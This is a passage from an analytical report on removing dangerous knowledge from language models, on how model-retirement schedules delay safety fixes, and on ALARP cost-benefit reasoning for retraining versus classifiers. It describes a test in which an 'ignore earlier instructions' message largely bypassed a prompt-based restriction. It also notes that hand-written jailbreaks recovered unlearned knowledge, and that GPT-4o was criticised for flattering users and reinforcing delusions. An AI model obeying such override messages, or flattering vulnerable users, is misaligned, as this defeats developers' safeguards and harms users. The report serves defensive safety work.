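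$N$ is random noise, $\alpha$ sets the extent of the damage and $\beta$ sets the amount of noise. With $\alpha$ at 0.6 and $\beta$ at 0.1, a weight of 0.50 and a noise value of 0.2 give 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2, or about 0.21, so most of the damage comes from shrinking the weight. Training then repairs the model by making it copy the outputs of the undamaged unlearned version, until it recovers at least 95% of that version's performance on the wanted skills or has gone through the pretraining data once.

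Damaging the model more makes the unwanted skill harder to recover but takes more compute to repair. For Korean, the relationship was roughly linear, and even an $\alpha$ of 0.2 made a noticeable difference. For arithmetic, $\alpha$ had to be about 0.55 or more to do so. At the strongest setting, UNDO matched the filtered model's resistance to relearning with 60–80% of the compute of full retraining. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires labeling every document. Developers who have difficulty sorting their data may value this more than the saved compute.

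These figures come from tiny models and subjects that are easy to separate. Lee and colleagues also tried UNDO on dangerous biology and hacking, using a Gemma 2 model with about 2 billion weights. UNDO slowed relearning on both subjects, but general knowledge fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. They attribute this to too little repair training, which used text equal to only 0.015% of the model's pretraining corpus. They expect a developer with full resources to do better, which is plausible but untested.

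Distillation can also train a model to follow an instruction without being prompted. In *DUET* (2026), researchers prompted a model not to discuss Harry Potter, then trained it to behave that way without the prompt. They scored how closely its answers matched the forbidden facts. The original model scored about 40. With the prompt it scored 4.5, but a message telling it to ignore earlier instructions raised that to 37.6. The same message raised the distilled model's score only from 6.0 to 7.3. The distilled model resisted this message better than the system prompt did, but the test did not measure resistance to further training. DUET also trains the existing weights, so Lee and colleagues' experiment with the bilingual model gives reason to doubt that the knowledge has gone.

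### Damage to neighbouring subjects

Unlearning methods from autumn 2026 have mostly tried to reduce side effects. Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RA2*, found that a model can keep its general knowledge after RMU and still fail on a harmless question that appears near a word associated with a dangerous topic. The RMU model correctly named the pigment that makes plants green, but it wrote gibberish when the same question followed a preface with terms such as "biosecurity".

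RMU moves the activations for dangerous text towards a random target, where the later layers can't use them, and this also disrupts harmless questions on nearby topics. Ling and colleagues' method, RA², moves these activations towards ones the later layers can use. It keeps 5,000 reference points drawn from the activations for harmless text and trains the model to move each dangerous token's activations towards the nearest few. The model then processes a dangerous passage somewhat as it would process ordinary prose.

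The table compares the methods at similar levels of forgetting, averaging ten runs for each. For the last column, a WMDP question was placed before a general-knowledge question, and only the answer to the general-knowledge question was scored. RMU-LAT adds adversarial training to RMU, which should make the removal more persistent.

| Model | Method | Weapons-related biology | General knowledge | General knowledge after a dangerous question |
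|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | None | 63.7% | 58.1% | 55.9% |
| | RMU | 28.6% | 56.5% | 29.5% |
| | RMU-LAT | 30.6% | 57.5% | 24.5% |
| | RA² | 29.8% | 56.6% | 42.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 76.2% | 72.9% | 73.0% |
| | RMU | 36.3% | 57.3% | 44.5% |
| | RMU-LAT | 31.9% | 58.6% | 46.9% |
| | RA² | 31.0% | 66.6% | 50.6% |

On Zephyr-7B, the model Li and colleagues used in 2024, the methods score almost the same on the ordinary test, but the last column shows that RMU brings the model close to guessing. RA² does clearly better, though a virologist would still notice its losses. It loses about 14 points in that column on Zephyr-7B and 22 on the newer Qwen3-8B, where it also loses about 6 points of general knowledge without any dangerous context. The main experiments measure these side effects, not how fast the knowledge returns after further training, so they show that RA² is more precise than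 RMU but not that its removal lasts longer.

Tang and Khanna try to reduce the overlap directly by adding a training term that groups the activations for forget data together and pushes them away from the activations for retain data. Their theory is that a subject is easier to remove once the model represents it separately. They added the term to five existing methods, and it improved a combined score for forgetting and usefulness in all 25 comparisons. It reduced one measure of overlap by up to 88%, and they report that it also made forgotten knowledge harder to recover.

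Standard optimisers adjust each weight separately, but Choi and colleagues used one that adjusts all the numbers in a table of weights together. They tested it on TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors, and combined memorisation, privacy and usefulness into one score. In one test on a model with about 3 billion weights, the unlearning method NPO scored 0.61 with the standard optimiser and 0.72 with theirs, against 0.74 for a model retrained without the data. But NPO scored 0.71 with a different existing optimiser, so much of the gain came from comparing against a weak baseline. They also report that less of the unlearned knowledge returned after further training. But TOFU's facts are invented, so the model had learned them recently, and Deeb and Roger's warning about recently learned knowledge applies to that result.

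### Reserving a removable part of the network

Pretraining normally spreads knowledge of a subject through the whole network, but a developer can control where that knowledge is stored during training. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) does this by masking the gradients, which determine how each weight changes, so that each piece of text updates only certain weights. Text on a chosen subject updates only a reserved region, and deleting that region removes the model's knowledge of the subject.

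*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) refines this method. When the model trains on dangerous text, such as a virology paper, only the reserved weights change. When it trains on harmless text, the software temporarily sets the reserved weights to zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. After training, the developer sets them to zero permanently. The earlier method blocked the correction signal as it passed back through the activations, which also altered the updates to other weights. The newer one blocks only the weight updates, which disturbs training less and leaves less knowledge of the dangerous subject in the other weights.

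With gradient routing, as with filtering, the developer has to choose the subject and sort the text before pretraining. But a single run yields both a full model and one without the subject, so the developer can serve the full model to approved virologists and the other to everyone else. The developer can also test what the full model can do before deciding whether to remove the subject. Cloud and colleagues found that routing worked even when they applied it to only a limited part of the relevant data. This matters because a small rise in labelling errors makes filtering much less effective, as Rathi and Radford showed.

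*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies the idea to models that already exist. It uses mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router scores them for each token and uses only the highest scorers. The method trains a set of target experts to hold the dangerous subject. It freezes the parts of the network that all tokens share and trains only the experts and the routers. Dangerous text updates the target experts, and general text updates the original ones. On general text, the software also changes the routers' scores $r_i$ before they choose:

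$$\tilde r_i = \begin{cases} r_i & \text{for an original expert} \\ -\infty & \text{for a target expert} \end{cases}$$

A score of minus infinity can never be among the highest, so only the original experts process general text. Training no longer reinforces the dangerous knowledge they already contain, so that knowledge should decay. The developer can then remove the target experts.

If this works, it would be the closest thing to data filtering for a finished model. It depends on the old knowledge decaying instead of lying dormant in the original experts, and ordinary unlearning has failed on this point. Running a test like Deeb and Roger's on the model after removing its target experts would measure how much of that knowledge remains.

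### When unlearning is good enough

In a hosted service, unlearning can replace data filtering as one of several safeguards. Ordinary users can send prompts but can't change the weights, so it matters less that unlearned information is easy to relearn. If a classifier fails, a jailbreaker can extract less from an unlearned model. The classifier is still needed, though. Deeb and Roger note that hand-written jailbreaks recovered information from RMU models that had withstood many automated jailbreaks.

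Customers who fine-tune a hosted model weaken this protection, whether or not they mean to. Li and colleagues suggest unlearning again after a customer's fine-tuning and before serving the result. That seems practical, since each run of RMU or RA² took Ling and colleagues one to five minutes on 7- and 8-billion-weight models. Testing each customer's model afterwards would take longer than the unlearning.

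Even as a substitute for data filtering, unlearning has the drawback of harming honest users. A developer can exempt a verified laboratory from a classifier, but unlearning removes a subject for everyone who uses that snapshot. Li and colleagues propose keeping the original model for approved users, which makes unlearning workable for virology and computer security but requires maintaining two models. For a narrow subject that few people have a legitimate reason to study, such as methods of evading DNA screening, one unlearned model may be enough.

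Methods that only adjust existing weights are not an adequate substitute for filtering when anyone can download the model. The recovery rates show that most of the knowledge would remain in the published weights, even if the model does not normally use it. The same applies to a hosted model if its weights are stolen. Distilling the unlearned model into fresh or heavily damaged weights is the only method here with evidence of matching a filtered model's resistance, but it was tested on models of 100 million weights, with Korean and long division as the knowledge to remove. A developer planning to publish a large model should still prefer filtering, or reserve a removable region during pretraining.

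Unlearning followed by distillation makes much more sense for developers who already plan to distil a model. Lee and colleagues observe that unlearning the large model first adds little to the cost of a planned distillation. The smaller model then starts without much of the knowledge that unlearning only hid in the larger one. The larger model still contains that knowledge, however, as does any copy of it.

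## Model snapshots, retirement dates and how a fix reaches users

Unlearning and refusal training both produce new weights, which protect no one until customers start using them. Some customers keep calling the old weights for years, so the rules for choosing and retiring a model can delay a fix for longer than the training does.

### Moving names and pinned snapshots

Software that calls a model through an API names the model in every request. The weights behind some of these names can change while the customer's code stays the same. On Google Cloud, an "auto-updated alias" switches to each new stable version as soon as Google releases it. OpenAI has a similar name, "chat-latest", which began serving GPT-5.5 when that model replaced GPT-5.3 in ChatGPT, according to CIO&Leader's *ChatGPT just replaced GPT-5.3 with GPT-5.5*.

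Other names contain a date and always refer to the same weights. A company that writes "claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929" into its software has pinned that snapshot and will get those weights until they are retired.

People who use a chat app have much less control. In *Why did 5.5 Medium switch to 5.6 Sol?*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, ShaggyBeats complained that ChatGPT's Medium setting had moved to a new model without warning. A reply confirmed that Medium and the two settings above it now ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

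Businesses pin a snapshot because they have tested that set of weights. An insurer might use a model to sort claims letters into 40 categories and spend a month adjusting the prompt until errors are rare. A newer model could be better on average and still sort some letters differently, or wrap its answer in a sentence that the insurer's software can't read. Pinning lets the insurer choose when to deal with these changes. Microsoft, which sells access to models from OpenAI and other companies through its Azure cloud, promises that the weights of a generally available version stay fixed and that security patches to the surrounding software don't affect its outputs.

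A pin holds only the weights still. Customers got both of Anthropic's changes to Fable 5's classifiers without switching models.

### Two fixes on their way to users

Suppose a developer learns that a new jailbreak gets its models to explain how to make a poison. It trains a text classifier on the technique and connects the classifier to the serving software three days later. Every request goes through that software, whichever snapshot it is for, so the classifier covers all the pinned snapshots at once and customers don't have to do anything. A probe would take longer, because each snapshot needs its own.

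The developer also trains the model to refuse these requests and releases the result as a new snapshot after 50 days, about the interval between the two versions of GPT-5 in OpenAI's mental-health repair. Customers on a moving name get it that day. Pinned customers get it when they change the name in their software, and the developer can force them to do so only by retiring the old snapshot. If it announces the retirement on the day of the release, and pinned customers move at an even rate until the deadline, the number of requests that the unrepaired weights answer is

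$$E = qT + \tfrac{1}{2}\,q_p N$$

Here $q$ is the number of requests per day, $T$ the days until the new snapshot is ready, $q_p$ the daily requests to pinned snapshots and $N$ the notice period in days. Take an invented service with 100 million requests a day, 60 million of them pinned, and 180 days' notice. In millions of requests,

$$E = 100 \times 50 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 60 \times 180 = 5{,}000 + 5{,}400 = 10{,}400$$

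Only 300 million requests arrive before the classifier is running. Slightly more than half of the 10.4 billion requests come from the notice period, so even if training were instant, the old weights would still handle 5.4 billion. These figures don't measure harm. The retrained weights would resist some attacks that the classifier will miss.

Snapshots can stay in service for years. In October 2025, OpenAI repaired GPT-5's answers to people in distress, but API customers can call a GPT-5 snapshot dated 7 August 2025 until 11 December 2026, 14 months after the repair. (OpenAI compared the repaired model with a version dated 15 August, which may not have the same weights as the 7 August snapshot.) An older model, gpt-4-0613, from June 2023, stayed callable until 23 October 2026, according to an OpenAI email that a customer posted on the company's forum as *Deprecation notice*.

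### Notice periods

Developers retire old models partly to free computing capacity for new ones, as Anthropic's *Model deprecations* explains. In its email, OpenAI gave reliability and simpler model selection as its reasons.

The cloud companies that resell models set their own rules. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers models from many developers through its Bedrock service. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* covers models that were added to Bedrock before 7 September 2026, and *Model lifecycle* covers later ones. Oracle's *Model Retirement Dates (Dedicated Mode)* applies to models running on capacity reserved for one customer. Google has separate rules for Google Cloud and for its developer API, and *Gemini deprecations* lists the dates for the API. The Microsoft and Google entries below date from May and June 2026, and the others from the autumn.

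| Service | Rule | Example | Faster retirement for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | At least six months' notice, three for specialised variants, perhaps two weeks for previews | GPT-5: notice 11 June 2026, shutdown 11 December 2026 | Yes, for safety or compliance |
| Anthropic API | At least 60 days' notice | Claude Sonnet 4.5: notice 30 September 2026, retirement 30 November 2026 | No stated exception |
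| Google developer API | Earliest possible date first, exact date later | Gemini 2.5 Pro: release 17 June 2025, shutdown no earlier than 16 October 2026 | No stated exception |
| Google Cloud | Date announced after the next stable version appears; closed to new users a month before | Gemini 2.0 Flash: release 5 February 2025, retirement 1 June 2026 | No stated exception |
| Microsoft Azure | Retirement 18 months after launch, with a reminder at least 60 days before | Two GPT-4o versions from 2024: retirement 31 March 2026 | Yes, for compliance or security |
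| AWS Bedrock, older models | At least 12 months in service and six months' notice | Claude Sonnet 4.5: notice 8 October 2026, end 8 April 2027 | No stated exception |
| AWS Bedrock, newer models | Six months' or 45 days' notice, depending on the model | GPT-6.1 Sol: follows OpenAI's own terms | Yes for GPT-6.1 Sol, through OpenAI's terms |
| Oracle, dedicated | For many models, at least six months after the first replacement appears | Cohere Command R+: release 14 November 2024, retirement 10 July 2026 | No stated exception |

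In 2025, Anthropic gave users of Claude Opus 3 more than six months' notice before retiring the model, but every retirement it announced between February and September 2026 came with 60 to 62 days' notice. For customers who wait until the deadline, a weight-level fix can therefore arrive about four months sooner on Anthropic's API than on OpenAI's.

### GPT-5.5 at two speeds

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026 and added it to the API the next day with additional safeguards (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑5.5*, 2026). From 14 October, less than six months later, subscribers could no longer choose the model in ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work or Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. *Новую GPT-5.5 уже отправляют на пенсию. Модель исчезнет из ChatGPT 14 октября* (Jin, 2026) had reported the plan on 17 September, so users had about four weeks to prepare.

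API customers kept access to GPT-5.5. According to Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex*, Codex users who signed in with a subscription had to switch models, but those who used an API key could keep using GPT-5.5.

As of mid-November, OpenAI had not scheduled GPT-5.5 for retirement from the API. Under OpenAI's six-month rule, the model should stay available there until at least mid-May 2027, unless the company invokes the safety exception. Any safety training in GPT-5.6 Sol that GPT-5.5 lacks therefore reached subscribers at least seven months before OpenAI can require API customers to adopt it.

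The difference is reasonable because a person can adapt to a slightly different answer, whereas the insurer's letter-sorting software can't. Some customers using OpenAI's own products still had to make changes, though. When GPT-5.4 left Codex in August, OpenAI told customers in its release notes, *Белешке о издању*, to update default settings, custom agents and scheduled tasks. According to *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, OpenAI automatically moves enterprise and university workspaces to its newest models, but those workspaces can switch on older models for a limited transition.

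OpenAI usually retires a model from ChatGPT before removing it from the API. It removed the reasoning model o3 from ChatGPT on 26 August 2026, for example, but is keeping it in the API until 11 December. With GPT-4.5 the order was the opposite. The Decoder reports that OpenAI had already removed it from the API when it announced the model's removal from ChatGPT.

### Retirement for safety

OpenAI's list of retirements doesn't attribute any of them to safety. The one most likely to have been made for safety reasons is the retirement of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from the API. OpenAI gave three months' notice, on 14 October 2026 for a shutdown on 14 January 2027. Its policy promises six months for generally available models and gives only safety and compliance as reasons for shorter notice. But OpenAI published no reason, and it is retiring four models from two families on the same day, which looks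 more like a general clear-out than a response to a danger in one of them. Three months would also be a slow response to an urgent problem.

The clear cases of rapid withdrawal for safety, the GPT-4o update of April 2025 and Fable 5, involved newly released models that few businesses depended on yet. Customers have had much longer to build on an older model, so its developer has more reason to add a classifier and keep serving the same weights until the scheduled retirement date.

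### What moving costs a customer

Some old code stops working when users switch models. Newer Claude models reject most uses of "temperature", a setting that controls how varied the answers are, and recent versions of Anthropic's Python library raise an error if a program passes it. Kore.ai, which sells software for building business chatbots, had to tell its customers that Microsoft was retiring older versions of GPT-4o. Customers could move to a later GPT-4o without changing their prompts, or to GPT-5, which used a different name for the setting that limits an answer's length. The later GPT-4o was itself due to retire on 1 October 2026, so customers who chose it would have to migrate again.

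Testing usually takes longer than editing. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests through both models and compare their answers, response times and costs. It is also closing its hosted evaluation tool on 30 November 2026, 11 days before the GPT-5 snapshots shut down, so customers who test there have to move their tests. Fine-tuned models retire with their base model, and OpenAI will accept no new self-serve fine-tuning jobs after 6 January 2027. A business with a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, which shuts down eight days after that, must repeat its training on another model by 6 January or go without a fine-tuned model.

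The replacement model may be more expensive. When OpenAI set the retirement date for GPT-5.5, the Chinese technology outlet Xinzhiyuan objected that newer models use more tokens to reason before answering, which raises bills. Whether bills rise depends on the replacement, since OpenAI had cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% in July.

Sometimes a model has no good replacement yet. An Azure customer named Daniel wrote that his company's service depended on a transcription model, and that Azure showed him nothing to update it to. In *Clarification on Stable Replacement Models for gemini-2.5-flash and gemini-2.5-pro*, a company running Gemini 2.5 in production asked Google about stable replacements because the successors on offer were previews. By June 2026 Google had a stable replacement for the Flash model, but it still recommended a preview in place of 2.5 Pro. Google can close a preview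 with two weeks' notice, according to a reply to Vu_Thanh_Tung in *Gemini 3 Flash Preview support lifecycle*.

In regulated work, a new snapshot may also need approval. A hospital that has validated one snapshot for summarising discharge letters may need its clinical-safety committee to approve the next, and a bank may have to repeat an independent review. Neither can count on finishing within Anthropic's 60-day notice period. Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer*, a practitioner's blog, advises readers to check AWS's terms before pinning a snapshot, because 45 days is less than a quarter's planning time.

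Users had campaigned to keep GPT-4o, but OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 and moved existing conversations to newer models. Business, enterprise and university customers could use it in custom GPTs, their tailored versions of ChatGPT, until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. VentureBeat reports that one critic, Terre, thought GPT-4o's training had made it prone to flattery and to reinforcing delusions, in ways that could look like care. He saw the campaign as evidence that the model was unsafe.

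User protests are weak evidence that a retired model was harmful, because people also protest when a company discontinues something harmless. There is better evidence from the clinicians who evaluated OpenAI's October 2025 fix, who found fewer undesired answers from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. Retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT therefore probably made the service safer, although people who relied on it for company lost something they valued.

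### Resellers and private copies

Anthropic's retirement dates apply only on platforms that it operates. Bedrock and Google Cloud run Claude themselves and set their own dates, so the same model can be retired at different times on different platforms. Claude Sonnet 4.5 left the Claude chat app's menu on 15 May 2026, according to Hong's *Anthropic Has Been Interviewing Its Models Before Retiring Them*. It leaves Anthropic's API on 30 November and Bedrock on 8 April 2027, nearly 11 months after it left the app.

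Retirement dates also vary by region. Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2025, yet Bedrock customers in Mumbai, Singapore and Seoul could use it until 13 November 2026. Staying on an older model may cost extra. Barking Iguana gives Bedrock's rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in its extended period as $6 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. Some resellers retire a model before its developer does. Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026* set 1 May as the end date for Claude Opus 4 on its data platform, six weeks before Anthropic's date.

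These arrangements can slow system-level fixes too, because a classifier protects only the servers that run it. Where a partner operates the serving software, the developer has to supply the new classifier, and the partner has to install it and check that it doesn't break the service. The published lifecycle rules set deadlines for retiring old weights but not for installing new safeguards, so outsiders can't tell how long this takes. If Bedrock uses a probe on Sonnet 4.5, someone will have to maintain it until April 2027, months after Anthropic's own customers have stopped using the model.

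Private capacity adds another delay. Microsoft upgrades standard deployments automatically, but customers with reserved capacity must migrate themselves. The switch takes 20 to 30 minutes with no downtime, so most of the wait comes from testing and deciding. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity for a model after its public shutdown, and AWS allows private arrangements between a customer and the model's developer. Contracts for these copies would need to say who installs a new classifier and how soon. AWS has accepted a similar term for GPT-6.1 Sol on Bedrock, where OpenAI keeps its right to shorten notice for safety.

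If the model runs on the customer's own machines, a fix takes effect only when the customer installs it. If the customer downloaded open weights, the developer may not know whom to notify about a fix.

### Forcing customers to move

An attacker can choose which snapshot to call, so when the classifiers fail, the remaining protection depends on the least resistant snapshot still in service. Each snapshot also needs its own tests, and customers whose software works have little reason to switch snapshots before a retirement deadline.

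The argument for forced migration is weaker for misuse, because older models are usually less capable. A jailbroken model from 2023 gives a would-be poisoner less help than a jailbroken GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic relies on the same difference when it sends flagged Fable 5 requests to an older model. The argument is stronger when the fault is in how a model treats ordinary users, because flattery or false reassurance can do harm without a jailbreak, even when the model isn't especially capable.

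A new snapshot may be worse in some respects than the one it replaces, as the repaired GPT-5 and GPT-6.2 Astra both were. Customers who are forced to switch give up a model whose weaknesses their staff have learned to work around for one with weaknesses that nobody has found yet. If every customer switches together, a new fault affects them all at once. Anthropic acknowledges that retirement creates safety risks and takes old models away from researchers who need them for comparison. It has promised to preserve the old models' weights.

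According to Microsoft, customers can keep a standard deployment on one model version or let it update automatically, and they can change this policy later. They can upgrade when a new default appears, upgrade only when the current version expires, or never upgrade, in which case the deployment returns errors after the retirement date. Microsoft grants no extensions, so even the most cautious customers have to change versions within 18 months of a model's launch.

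Conventional software has another remedy, a security patch that fixes an old version without changing its other features. A developer could do the same with a model by training a narrow repair into an old snapshot and releasing it under a new date. Kore.ai's customers had a similar option, since a later version of GPT-4o worked with their existing prompts, while GPT-5 required changes to them. The developer would have to train and test a separate repair for each snapshot, which makes sense only for serious faults in widely used models. Without such a patch, a customer who wants one repair has to accept a whole new model.

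## Comparing the cost of retraining with the cost of attaching a safeguard

A developer that finds a dangerous weakness in a deployed model can retrain it, which has a large one-time cost, or attach a classifier, which adds a small cost to every request. Under the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") principle, the developer may forgo either measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. To apply this test numerically, the developer has to put a monetary value on the harm each measure would prevent.

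### The test as a ratio

HSE expresses the test as a division. A duty-holder may leave a measure out if its costs divided by its benefits exceed a number called the disproportion factor. For a safeguard on a model already in service, the condition becomes

$$\frac{C}{h\,f\,N} > D$$

$C$ is the safeguard's cost to the developer over the rest of the model's service life. $h$ is the harm expected each year with the existing safeguards, which is the probability of each kind of harm multiplied by its value in money, summed over all kinds. $f$ is the fraction of that harm the new safeguard would remove, and $N$ is the number of years the model will stay in service. $D$ is the disproportion factor, which would be 1 in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The paper *ALARP* tries to reconcile that kind of analysis with gross disproportion.

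HSE gives the example of a chemical plant that could explode, killing 20 people and injuring 340. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant has 25 years left. HSE values a death at £1,336,800 in 2003 prices and injuries at less, so eliminating the risk is worth only £9,283. If that figure is multiplied by 10, the company might still have to spend about £93,000. Goodfellow (2025) puts the value of a death at about £2 million after inflation in *CBA to demonstrate ALARP update*, a presentation for pipeline operators.

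The factor of 10 is a convention. HSE told the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station that costs could be up to three times the benefits for risks to workers, twice for low risks to the public and ten times for high ones. HSE still lists those figures as the starting point for nuclear sites and reports similar rules of thumb for other hazardous installations. In the explosion example, it calls a factor above 10 unlikely. A presentation at a meeting of Britain's pipeline operators gave the usual ceiling as about 30 (UKOPA, 2006). HSE has withdrawn its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for major-hazard sites, so that document doesn't help in choosing between 10 and 30.

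A factor of ten is still a sensible starting point for a frontier model. HSE applied that factor to an explosion that was very unlikely but would kill many people, and it expects duty-holders to justify using a smaller one.

### Prices from 2025 and 2026

Developers rarely publish what a model cost to train. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry's use of computing power, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The total cost would be between $130 million and $1.2 billion, or about $390 million using the geometric mean of each range.

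When only the amount of computation is known, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert it into dollars:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{operations}}{\text{chip speed}\times\text{utilisation}\times 3600}\times\text{price per chip-hour}$$

The hypothetical model in Buhl and colleagues' safety case took 10^26 operations to train. Training it on chips with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second, running at 25% of that speed and costing $2 an hour each, would cost about $225 million. Denain and Wu's ranges for utilisation and price put the cost between $120 million and $560 million.

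The final training run is a small part of what a developer spends on research. Denain and Wu estimate that it accounted for about 10% of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024, and for 12% and 23% at two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. Most of the rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. A developer that reuses a known training recipe but removes dangerous text from the data doesn't have to repeat those experiments, so the cost of the final run is a better estimate of the cost of retraining than total research spending.

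That estimate has probably risen since 2024, because Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) uses the S-1 that Anthropic published in October 2026, before selling shares to the public, to estimate that the company spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. If between 10% and 23% of that paid for final training runs, Anthropic spent $0.6 billion to $1.3 billion on them in six months, spread over several models.

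Post-training costs less than pretraining, but the published range is wide. Epoch AI assumed that turning a base model into one of OpenAI's early reasoning models took between 1% and 30% of the base model's compute. For a $500 million base model, that would be $5 million to $150 million. A narrow safety repair should need less training. However, Denain and Wu assume that reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pretraining, which raises the price of each operation. These figures also leave out the cost of staff and outside experts, such as the clinicians who worked on GPT-5.

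Serving costs are better documented. Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026, and Tom's Hardware estimates that free access cost up to $640 million more. Classifiers screen free traffic too, so the relevant annual total is between $4.8 billion and $6 billion. A 1% overhead would cost roughly $50 million to $60 million a year, and the 23.7% overhead that Anthropic measured for its 2025 system would cost over $1.1 billion. TechSpot reports that OpenAI's cost of revenue in 2025 was $7.5 billion, based on accounts made public in Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*.

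There is no published figure for the cost of false positives, but Anthropic's accounts give a sense of scale. The company spends about 15 cents on serving for every dollar of revenue, so a safeguard that adds 1% to serving costs takes about 0.15% of revenue. If it loses more than that in business from wrongly blocked customers, false positives cost it more than the computing does.

Delay can cost even more. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion (Bloomberg, cited in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), or $5.6 billion a month. A developer that holds back a new model keeps selling the old one, so it loses only the extra revenue the new one would have brought. If the new model would have raised revenue by 10%, each month of delay would cost about $560 million before subtracting savings on serving, which is as much as a large training run.

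### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. A model costs $1 billion a year to serve and has one year of service left. Without further safeguards, the expected harm from misuse over that year is $300 million. A classifier would prevent 90% of it, or $270 million. At 1% overhead the classifier costs $10 million, and the ratio of its cost to the harm it prevents is 0.04. At 23% overhead it costs $230 million, and the ratio is 0.85. Both ratios are below 1, so even an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would favour the classifier.

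Retraining costs $500 million once and halves whatever harm remains. With the classifier running, $30 million remains, so retraining saves $15 million:

$$\frac{500}{30 \times 0.5 \times 1} \approx 33$$

If a developer may skip a safeguard only when it costs more than 10 times what it saves, adding a $10 million classifier can remove the requirement to retrain. Without the classifier, a $500 million training run would save $150 million. The ratio of cost to savings would be 3.3, so the developer would have to retrain. With the classifier in place, retraining would save less and the ratio would rise above 10, so the developer could skip it.

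The result also depends on the choice of factor. At a factor of 2, HSE's figure for low risks to the public, the developer could skip retraining even without a classifier. At a factor of 30, the ratio of 33 would be just high enough to justify skipping it.

The next table changes one thing at a time. Except in the first row, the classifier is in place.

| Situation | Harm the measure removes | Cost | Ratio | Required at a factor of 10? |
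|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining, no classifier | $150m | $500m | 3.3 | Yes |
| Retraining, classifier in place | $15m | $500m | 33 | No |
| Ten times the expected harm | $150m | $500m | 3.3 | Yes |
| Four years of service left | $60m | $500m | 8.3 | Yes |
| Classifier removes only 60% of the harm | $60m | $500m | 8.3 | Yes |
| Data filtering in a planned run, low estimate | $15m | $4m | 0.3 | Yes |
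| Data filtering in a planned run, high estimate | $15m | $90m | 6 | Yes |

Retraining becomes compulsory when the model has at least three years and four months left in service. OpenAI kept one GPT-4 snapshot available for about that long, which is unusual. GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading model for only four months (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026, *Can AI companies become profitable?*), although API customers could use it for longer. HSE allows a duty-holder to discount future safety benefits by up to 1.5% a year, but this hardly matters over such periods, raising the ratio from 8.3 to 8.5 in the four-year case.

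The example assumes that the new weights are ready on the first day of the remaining year. If training, testing and migrating customers take six months, retraining saves only $7.5 million and the ratio doubles to 67.

If the classifier prevents less than two thirds of the harm, retraining becomes compulsory again. Anthropic's classifiers stopped about 95% of machine-generated jailbreaks in its 2025 tests, but the fraction of harm prevented could be well below two thirds if most of the expected harm comes from the few attackers skilled enough to get through.

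The last two rows assume that the developer was going to train a successor anyway, with the same expected harm, classifier and service life, so only the extra cost of filtering counts. In *Deep Ignorance*, filtering added 0.83% to the computation and 18% to the chip time, so it would add about $4 million or $90 million to a $500 million run, depending on the measure. Either way, the developer has to filter, unless removing the text makes the model so much less useful that lost sales change the result. HSE's advice to fit safeguards during a plant's planned shutdowns follows the same logic.

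### Which measure comes first

The result depends on which safeguard the developer assesses first. In the example, it assessed the classifier first, spent $10 million and left $30 million of expected harm. If it had assessed retraining first, the ratio of cost to harm removed would have been 3.3, so under the same rule it would have had to retrain. That would have left $150 million of expected harm. A $10 million classifier would have removed $135 million of that, so the developer would have had to attach it too. In total it would have spent $510 million and left $15 million of expected harm.

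The answer changes if both measures are assessed as a package. Together they cost $510 million and remove $285 million of harm, a ratio of 1.8, which is far below 10. This approach has some support, because HSE expects a duty-holder to adopt the reasonably practicable combination that leaves the least risk. But it can also let a wasteful measure pass. If the developer bundled the classifier with an $800 million measure that removed only $1 million of harm, the pair would still pass, with a ratio of about 3.

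The developer can avoid this by taking the measures in order of their ratios, lowest first, and recalculating the remaining harm after each one. This also fits HSE's rule that a duty-holder should count only the costs necessary and sufficient to reduce the risk, with no "gold plating". The developer would then attach the classifier and not retrain. A short post-training run might still be required. If it could remove half of the remaining $30 million in harm, its ratio would be 0.3 at the bottom of Epoch AI's range and 10 at the top.

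A developer could abuse this approach by attaching a mediocre safeguard to make a better one look too expensive. Suppose it picks a classifier that removes 70% of the expected harm when one that removes 90% costs slightly more. Retraining would then prevent $45 million of harm at a cost 11 times that amount, so the developer would not have to retrain and would leave $90 million of expected harm in place. An assessor therefore has to compare the alternatives at each step before accepting the next calculation. The better classifier would remove another $60 million of harm, so the developer would have to use it unless it cost over $600 million more.

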